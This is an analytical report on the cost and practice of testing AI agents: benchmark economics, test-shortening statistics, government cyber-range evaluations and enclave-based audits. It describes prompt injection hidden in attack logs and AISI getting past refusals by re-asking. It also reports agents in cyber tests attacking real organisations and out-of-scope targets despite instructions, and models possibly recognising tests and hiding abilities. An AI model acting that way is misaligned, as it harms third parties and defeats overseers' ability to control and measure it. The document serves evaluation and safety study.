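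Approval helps most if a company obtains it before an attack, so that it doesn't have to wait for a decision during one. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes a more specific check. The customer would send technical proof that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorized security team was analyzing them, and the provider could then lift its filters for that task alone. OpenMined, a nonprofit, is still testing the underlying technology. The check would be hard to get right during a break-in, because an intruder with stolen credentials can pass for an employee. Even if the check worked, the provider would still receive the logs.

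### The risks of open models

Open-weight models also carry security risks. An attack log contains text the attacker wrote, which could include instructions meant for a model reading the log. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the publicly known attacks it tried succeeded. When an automated system developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. A company that gives such a model access to its credentials should therefore limit what the model can do with them.

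The larger risk is to everyone else, since an attacker can download the same model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks. Users who run the model themselves can also remove its remaining safeguards, and no provider is watching for misuse. Delangue argues that attackers already ignore such limits and that defenders need equally capable tools. The July attack is weak evidence for that argument, because the attacking models were closed and their own developer had turned off the filters. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

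### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

US companies may lose the option Hugging Face used. In July 2026, sources told Axios that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models (Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*). SiliconANGLE describes a narrower target, US companies' use of Chinese open models, and says officials could also pressure companies without a formal ban. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would have required companies to get a license to access them. All of these options were still under discussion in July.

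But the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also treats open-weight models as strategic assets, and officials have said they want more of them built in the United States. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, used the Hugging Face case to argue for loosening the limits on American models. Looser limits would help defenders only if attackers benefited less, and the case cannot show that they would.

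A US ban would have left US defenders with weaker open models, since CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world when it came out. OpenMined notes reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to China's best systems, which could also reduce supply. Neither government could easily take back copies that people have already downloaded, but a US ban could make it illegal for a company like Hugging Face to use them.

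## What it costs to test agents

Hugging Face's model had to read one long record of agents at work. An agent benchmark produces hundreds of such records, and the tester pays for every token in them. The best public accounts of this cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts of nine models on nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, science and customer service. The rollouts cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each.

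Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports the fees that HAL paid to use models through APIs. A run here means one agent attempting every task in a benchmark once.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 307 | $56 | $276 |
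| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research results | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | Web research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software faults | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

At the median prices, testing one agent on all seven costs about $790.

### Why the same test can cost 500 times as much

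The cost of a run depends on the model's prices and on how much text the agent reads and writes:

cost = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40, so Opus cost at least 150 times as much for the same number of tokens.

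The agent software, or scaffold, greatly affects how many tokens an attempt uses. Many scaffolds resend the whole task history to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 20-step attempt reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 420,000 tokens. A 40-step attempt reads 1.64 million, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the cost. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, but the $2,829 in the table doesn't include these discounts.

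That $2,829 run used OpenAI's o3 model. HAL's results page *o3 Medium (April 2025)* shows that o3 answered 28.5 percent of GAIA's questions with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. With Open Deep Research, a scaffold designed for web research, it answered 32.7 percent for $136. At o3's price of $2 per million input tokens, the $2,829 run could have used as many as 8.6 million input tokens per question. HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page shows that DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, scored 36.4 percent with the general-purpose scaffold for $4.97, while the o3 run with the same scaffold cost 569 times as much.

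Readers can use HAL's Online Mind2Web pages for *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)* and *Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025)* to separate the effects of the model from those of the scaffold.

| Model | With SeeAct | With Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% for $171 | 32.0% for $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% for $246 | 40.0% for $1,577 |

Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use costs about nine times as much as GPT-5 with SeeAct and completes fewer tasks (120 instead of 127). Replacing GPT-5 with Sonnet 4 in SeeAct multiplies the cost by 1.4, and moving Sonnet 4 to Browser-Use multiplies it by another 6.4. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models generally did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct. An evaluator who gives every model the same scaffold to be fair may therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

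Spending more sometimes helps. The *Browser Use* page shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash with that scaffold cost $8.83 and completed 29 percent of the tasks, 11 percentage points less than Sonnet 4.

A tester can also let a model reason for longer before it acts. Kapoor and colleagues write in their abstract that this reduced accuracy in most runs, but their results show only that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. The higher setting gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning, so the comparison reveals little about much larger token budgets.

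### Shrinking question-and-answer tests

Benchmarks of plain questions used to be expensive too. Testing one model on HELM, a collection of benchmarks that Stanford released in 2022, could cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 GPU-hours. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that most of this computing was unnecessary. Their method first gives each model a few questions, then gives more only to the models that seem to be near the top. It often cut the computing by a factor of 100 and sometimes by 200, with little change in the ranking.

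It was safe to remove questions but not whole subject areas, because a different choice of subjects would probably have changed the ranking. Even the full benchmark could not reliably identify the best model.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, went further with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions. They estimated a model's score on the whole exam from 100 questions, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. Their method uses item response theory, which examiners developed for tests of people. In its simplest form, the theory gives the probability of a correct answer as:

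P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(aθ − b)</sup>)

Here θ is the model's ability, *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and a larger *b* makes the question harder. If *a* and *b* are both 2, a model with an ability of 0 has a 12 percent chance of answering correctly, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance. If both are 0.2, the chances are 45 and 55 percent, so the question hardly helps to distinguish the two models. Maia Polo and colleagues allow for several kinds of ability, but the principle is the same.

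The method works as follows:

1. Collect the answers of models that have already taken the whole exam. Maia Polo and colleagues had results for 395 models and used three quarters of them.
2. Estimate *a* and *b* for every question.
3. Sort the questions into 100 groups with similar values and choose the most typical question in each. These are the anchor items.
4. Give the new model only the anchor items. If an anchor represents 280 of the 14,000 questions, its answer counts for 2 percent of the score.
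5. Estimate the model's ability from its answers, predict how it would do on the other questions, and combine this prediction with the weighted score.

A simple random sample of 100 questions would typically give a score almost 4 points off for a model that gets 70 percent right. The time saved by using fewer questions matters on small machines. An M5 Max laptop can generate at most 154 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. At that speed, it would need 12.6 hours to write 14,000 answers of 500 tokens each, but under six minutes to write 100.

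However, very small tests cannot separate similar models. According to *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), the tinyBenchmarks method with 10 MMLU questions could reliably rank only models about 12.5 points apart. With 500 questions, it could separate models 2 points apart, but so could a random sample of 500.

The method also needs many earlier models' answers to the same questions. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the method may fail when a new model has an unusual pattern of strengths or is far more capable than earlier ones. A hospital that writes new questions about its own patients has no earlier results, so it would have to test dozens of models before it could shorten the test.

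### Why agent tests shrink less

Ndzomga shortened agent benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents had solved. In item response theory, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent, 0.21 at 30 or 70 percent, and 0.05 at 5 percent. The rule removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, which cut the cost of testing by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3.

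A larger reduction is difficult because agent benchmarks are already small. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks, so a hundredfold cut would leave less than one. Each remaining task is also still a long job with many calls to the model.

Agents also differ in more ways than plain models do. When Ndzomga predicted the scores of agents whose scaffold was missing from the earlier data, the best selection methods explained 65 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 90 percent when the scaffold could be familiar. They still ranked about 90 percent of pairs of agents in the right order. A shortened benchmark can therefore show which of two agents is better, but it is much less reliable for measuring how good either one is.

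This is a serious limitation for safety tests. An institute looking for a dangerous ability wants to know whether a model has it, not where the model ranks. It cares most about tasks that almost no earlier model could do, and Ndzomga's rule removes those tasks because they add mostly noise to a ranking.

Benchmarks that require the agent to train its own models are the hardest to shorten. One of them, MLE-Bench, gives an agent 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (EvalEval Coalition, 2026) estimates that running it with OpenAI's o1-preview costs about $5,500, made up of $2,700 for 1,800 GPU-hours at $1.50 an hour and about $2,800 in API fees.

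PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With o1, the API fees are about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. A judge model checks the work against 8,316 criteria for another $1,320, and GPU time brings the total to about $9,500. OpenAI offers a cheaper version that costs about $4,200, but it grades the code without running it, so it doesn't test whether the code reproduces the papers' results.

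EvalEval estimates that essentially no reduction is possible for such benchmarks (a factor of roughly one), but its only evidence is that nobody has published a general method. A tester could still run 10 PaperBench papers instead of 20 for about half the cost, though the result would be less precise.

### What repeats can and cannot fix

Even a full run of an agent benchmark is imprecise. If an agent has a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is:

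standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 50 tasks and a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 64 percent. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 625 tasks.

The uncertainty has two causes. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and the benchmark may happen to contain tasks that suit it. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the first kind of error. With *k* attempts at each task, the formula becomes:

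(standard error)² = variance between tasks ÷ *n* + variance between attempts ÷ (*n* × *k*)

Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on half the tasks and 20 percent of the time on the others. The variance between tasks is 0.09, and the variance between attempts on the same task is 0.16.

| Test | Rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one attempt each | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 tasks, eight attempts each | 400 | 4.7 points |
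| 50 tasks, unlimited attempts | Unlimited | 4.2 points |
| 400 tasks, one attempt each | 400 | 2.5 points |

For the same number of rollouts, adding new tasks helps much more than repeating existing ones, although someone has to write the new tasks. Repeats are more useful for comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks, because both agents face the same easy and hard ones.

Repeated runs also measure consistency, which a single run cannot. EvalEval cites a result from τ-bench, the family of tests that includes TAU-bench Airline, in which success fell from 60 percent on a single attempt to 25 percent when an agent had to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60 percent chance on every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only 0.6<sup>8</sup>, or 1.7 percent, of them. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. An airline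 would want to know which tasks are which, but repeating all of HAL's original rollouts eight times would cost about $320,000.

Adding more tasks also has limits if the aim is to compare the underlying models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 rollouts from HAL and a second collection, the Harbor Index. It measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking contains no noise. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold combinations scored at least 0.93. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because how well a scaffold works depends on the model.

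With an unlimited number of tasks from one benchmark, the reliability of a model ranking can rise no higher than:

M ÷ (M + S ÷ number of scaffolds)

M is the variance in the models' general ability, and S is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. If the two are equal, a test's reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold but can reach 0.8 with four. On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.1.

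For ranking models across many kinds of work, they recommend spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks. They project that using nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, and that careful allocation could cut the cost by up to 83 percent, or almost sixfold. This saving is larger than Ndzomga's, but it is a projection from a statistical model and applies only to broad rankings.

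### Does cost decide who can evaluate?

The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes better and more open evaluation, argued in April 2026 that money, rather than technical difficulty, is now the first obstacle for academics, journalists and government institutes that want to test frontier agents themselves. If only the companies that build models can afford reliable tests, outsiders cannot properly check those companies' claims.

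Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web for HAL because they expected it to cost about $20,000. OpenAI gave them API credits for testing its models, so a university project meant to check companies' claims relied partly on help from one of those companies. PaperBench is among the most expensive benchmarks. Testing six models on it three times each would cost $171,000 at EvalEval's price, which few university groups could pay.

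But the $40,000 paid for a whole leaderboard. Testing one agent once on the seven HAL benchmarks in the table would cost about $790 at median prices, and testing it eight times would cost about $6,300. EvalEval says that many evaluators are "already priced out" but names none. Adan and colleagues' study of African evaluation projects suggests that access to models and control over the work are often larger problems than cost. Ndzomga's total of $46,000 for 242 runs comes from HAL's own records, which by then included more runs. EvalEval calls it an independent reproduction of HAL's costs, but Ndzomga is a co-author of the HAL paper.

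Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

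At that rate, results that cost $40,000 would cost $4,000 to $8,000 to match a year later. This helps a hospital that wants an agent as good as last year's best, but not an institute that must test each new frontier model when it comes out. The estimate may also be too low, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

Evaluators can also save money by sharing logs. EvalEval's project Every Eval Ever provides a common format for results and tools that convert logs from popular testing software. Ndzomga's study and the one by Hardy and colleagues both used published rollouts that HAL had already paid for. But old logs cannot show how a new model behaves, and an evaluator who relies on a developer's logs has to trust the developer. Published material can also spoil a test. In HAL's runs of AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents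 found the correct answers online in eight cases instead of working them out.

Choosing a better scaffold can save more than either of these measures, as the o3 runs on GAIA show. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities has less freedom to choose a scaffold by price, because the cheapest one may not bring out everything a model can do.

None of these costs depends on where the tester is. HAL's software can run tasks on an ordinary computer and send only the model's part of the work to a remote service. HAL used hundreds of rented machines to finish in hours instead of weeks, but a tester with a laptop could get the same scores more slowly for the same API fees. For public benchmarks, money is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a datacenter. Private tests are different because the remote service receives whatever the agent reads.

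### Agent tests on one workstation

An agent test can run entirely on one machine only if it uses an open-weight model that fits on the machine, its environment works offline, and scoring is local. SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO and SciCode are good candidates because the agent writes code that programs can check. TAU-bench Airline uses a simulated database, but another language model plays the customer, so the machine would have to run that model too. GAIA, AssistantBench and Online Mind2Web all need the web.

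Little published evidence comes from fully local runs. HAL tested open-weight DeepSeek models but paid for them by the token, as it did for the other models. The closest example is the Stanford team's small Terminal-Bench test, in which an open-weight model did about as well on an Apple desktop as on a server.

The choice of scaffold also affects whether a local test is practical. On TAU-bench Airline, o3 cost 29 cents a task with a simple scaffold, which pays for at most 146,000 input tokens. If an open model used that many per task and the workstation processed 1,000 input tokens a second, processing the input for all 50 tasks would take about two hours. If the model used as many tokens as o3 did in its $2,829 run on GAIA, processing the input would take 16 days.

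Repeating a test is much cheaper on a machine the tester already owns. Eight attempts at the TAU-bench tasks would take about 16 hours of reading and cost little more than the electricity. The tester can also be sure that every attempt uses the same model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice. They also found that a service that resells access to many models may supply differently quantized versions under one name, so two runs a month apart may test different models.

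## Government tests of frontier cyber capability

Governments have the strongest case for large-scale testing because they want to know, before a model's release, whether it could break into a computer network on its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked this ability since 2023. It gives models far more tokens than most benchmarks allow and often tests them with some safety filters turned off.

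### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known test of this kind is "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks) with about 20 machines. An agent starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps to take over the rest. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview in May. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the open-weight Kimi K3 in July, as reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

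| Model | Attempts that finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. But the later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

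The Last Ones is easier to attack than most real companies because nobody defends the network and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), by contrast, a defending agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 kept attackers from taking over any of the 15 machines in one simulated network.

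By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI needed a harder test, so it worked with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger defenses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in December. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

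Zero Energy still had no security staff to respond to an attack, and AISI had to turn off one important Windows protection because it worked badly on simulated machines. A fault in the network's setup also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence of a jump in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but weaker evidence that Astra could defeat a well-run security team.

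### How the budget changes the result

An agent attacking a network can try something, see that it failed and try something else, so a larger token budget gives it more chances to succeed. AISI measured this effect with Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking skills, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the agent's earlier work to fit in the model's context window.

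The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Across the tasks, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log<sub>2</sub>(tokens)

Here *b* is the gain from each doubling of the token budget, and *a* sets the starting level. In an example from AISI, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The budget has doubled about 4.6 times, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The first 5.4 points require 2 million extra tokens, but going from 30 to about 35 percent would require another 50 million.

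AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a model's score is only a lower bound on what it can do if the score is still rising with more tokens when the test stops. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that Mythos Preview could not finish it.

The token budget also affects estimates of the length of task a model can handle. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that the best models succeed 80 percent of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget also makes progress look slower. AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to compare models over time, because without it the newest models solve nearly every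 task and their limits can't be estimated.

Researchers disagree about how far these curves keep rising. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind The Last Ones, found no plateau in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance eventually stopped improving for models from every period it examined, but that the largest useful budget grows over time. A limit that was more than enough for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

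More tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. A hospital testing medical answers therefore has less reason to pay for long runs than an institute testing cyberattacks.

Even the long runs are fairly cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running AISI's full set of 96 tasks five times would cost about $4,800. A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Measuring a success rate of about 30 percent to within 10 points would take about 80 such attempts, or $6,800.

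Costs rise when testers make many attempts at very hard problems. Epoch AI set a budget of $300 or 72 hours per problem in its FrontierMath Erdős runs, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

Irregular suggests finding the budget at which each success costs least, including the money spent on failed attempts. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker with limited money would spend. It is less suitable for estimating what a hostile government could do, since a government can afford to keep spending after the returns begin to fall.

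### Hardware and permission

AISI's tests need a lot of compute, but most of it can run in the developer's datacenter, where a closed model already runs. The simulated network needs much less. If each of the 20 machines in The Last Ones had 8 GB of memory, together they would need 160 GB, which fits in one ordinary server. A university could afford the hardware and the token fees for such a test.

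A university would have more trouble getting the right version of the model. CAISI and AISI tested the US models with their outer safeguards disabled. A university that bought access to the public version would run into refusals and could easily conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. Only the developer can disable those safeguards or provide the model before its release.

Even a government can lose permission to test new models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had already missed early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, as had every other organization outside the United States.

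The UK government announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Access still depends on voluntary agreements, and the minister responsible acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume its access is permanent.

Developers also have security reasons to limit access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven risks of admitting outside evaluators, including theft of the model and stolen login details. They argue that poorly understood risks lead developers to restrict access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The project, which Google supported, covered private evaluators and independent researchers, not governments. The argument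 still helps explain why a developer might trust a few well-secured institutes with an unreleased model and turn away a university.

The remaining requirement is skilled people. AISI needed SpecterOps to help build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. A small group could hire some of this expertise or use a range someone else had built, but it would also need people who could keep a capable attacking agent inside the test.

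### When tests reached real systems

Besides OpenAI, whose test led to the Hugging Face breach, several well-funded organizations failed to contain their cyber tests in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations during cyber tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

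OpenAI had a similar failure in a test with Irregular. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, and the model attacked a real website that it had misidentified as part of the exercise. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed all resulted from the same fault in one test scenario. It fixed the fault and notified those affected.

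AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in AISI's own testing. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In late July, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of harm.

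Ten of the 122 runs (8 percent) went wrong, but the rate differed greatly between models. Nine of the ten used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs, so about one in five of its runs went wrong. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. Some instructions made the task appear impossible within its limits, though agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had what they needed to succeed.

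AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. But the unauthorized activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months while it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the NCSC helped with this work and that most testing could resume at the start of October. OpenAI says it has also introduced stricter isolation and now monitors its agents' full records of work, including their reasoning.

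These incidents provide some support for using fewer, larger facilities. A small laboratory might not have noticed the traffic, and it would struggle to review 141,000 old runs or get help from a national security agency. We also know about these failures because large organizations looked for them and published what they found. Smaller testers may have had failures that nobody noticed.

But size did not prevent the failures, and sharing a facility can spread them. One fault in Irregular's scenario affected more than one customer's tests, and AISI's pause delayed its most dangerous tests all at once. Organizations of any size that test such agents need strict network controls and live monitoring. Large facilities can afford these protections more easily, but in July AISI had not yet put them in place for this test.

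The advantage of an offline test on local hardware is that an agent cannot attack a third party's website, because the model, the simulated network and the scoring all run on machines with no outside connection. Testers can run an open-weight model this way, but a closed model on its developer's servers needs a connection, which testers have to restrict.

Cutting off the internet also makes the test less realistic. AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra used a simulated internet instead. Help Net Security reports that Astra attacked simulated targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI thinks the main weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a simulation. This is a practical concern, since an agent that AISI had isolated for an earlier experiment identified the institute by name.

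### Testing open-weight models later

Outsiders who can't get a closed model before release can wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities. AISI's July comparison found that the wait was 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because there are only a few ranges.

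Kimi K3's results, also from July, fit this estimate. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, slightly more than Opus 4.6, which was then five months old. It also finished the range once, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

An outsider needs no permission to run these models, and their safeguards are a small obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused only occasionally, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' prices.

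Running the whole test on the outsider's own machines costs more and requires a server, because GLM-5.2 is far too large for a laptop. One attempt would take at least 2.8 hours and cost about $106, assuming the model processes 10,000 input tokens a second on eight H200 GPUs rented at the $38 an hour estimated earlier. Many universities and security companies could afford this, and they could use such a model to study how attacks unfold or which defenses stop them.

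However, the results would come too late to influence the closed model's release. The gap is also wide on the hardest tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 had no verified solutions on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in that set and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

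Models with similar ability can also behave differently. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions in AISI's July incident, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost as many runs, was responsible for the other two. A university could learn a great deal about cyberattacks from GLM-5.2 without finding out that Mythos 5 would act against real people to complete a test.

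## A safety benchmark run inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave could let an outsider test a closed model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge. They assume that the developer will not share its weights, that the auditor will share its test only with a regulator, and that a cloud company owns the computers.

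The design identifies secret files by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. Someone can therefore publish a hash to commit to the model or test they used without revealing its contents.

### Linking a compressed model to the original

An enclave may not have enough memory for the full model, so the audit may have to use a quantized copy. If the developer made the copy privately, nobody else could tell whether it came from the real product. An enclave therefore makes it:

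1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a public key and a secret key. It publishes an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts its model so that only this enclave can decrypt it, and uploads it.
3. The enclave decrypts the model, quantizes it and computes the hashes of both versions.
4. The enclave sends the quantized model back in encrypted form. It also signs the two hashes and publishes them in a transparency log, a public record that is hard to alter unnoticed.

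The signature proves that a known program made the small model from the large one. It does not prove that auditing the small model is "a valid approximation" of auditing the large one, although Schnabl and colleagues write that the developer can use it to convince others of this. Kadadekar found that quantization can make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests without making its text worse. The audit should therefore use the version that customers will get.

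### Signing the score

The audit itself runs in a fresh enclave:

1. The enclave publishes a new public key and attestation, which both the developer and the auditor check.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model. The auditor uploads the encrypted test questions and scoring code.
3. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the auditor's code in a sandbox, a restricted space from which it cannot interfere with the rest of the enclave's software.
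4. The code produces one overall score. The enclave publishes the score and an attestation containing the hashes of the model and the test, then shuts down.

Limiting the output to one score protects the developer, which cannot read the auditor's code and has to worry that the code will leak the model's weights. But a single score tells the auditor very little. In the prototype's exam test, the model got 51.4 percent of the answers right, or 57.4 percent excluding replies that the scoring program could not read. About 50 of the 500 replies must have been unreadable, which an auditor who received only the score would not have known.

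The published pseudocode also has a gap. According to the text, the signature covers the score, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the score separately. Someone who controlled the enclave's connection to the log could attach a different score. This is probably a slip, and adding the score to the signed data would fix it.

A correct signature proves that a given model got a given score on a given test, but not that the test was good or that the model behaved normally instead of recognizing the test and hiding what it could do. Users who see only the hash of a secret test have to trust the auditor and the regulator about the test's quality. The machine's operator might also be able to block a bad result and run the audit again, because Schnabl and colleagues do not try to defend against an operator who interrupts the service.

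### Checking the model that answers

An audit is of little use to customers if the developer can then serve them a different model. The last protocol lets a user check this:

1. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model. The enclave computes its hash and stops if the hash does not match the attestations.
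3. The user's software checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt.
4. The enclave runs the model and returns the answer, with a signature that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

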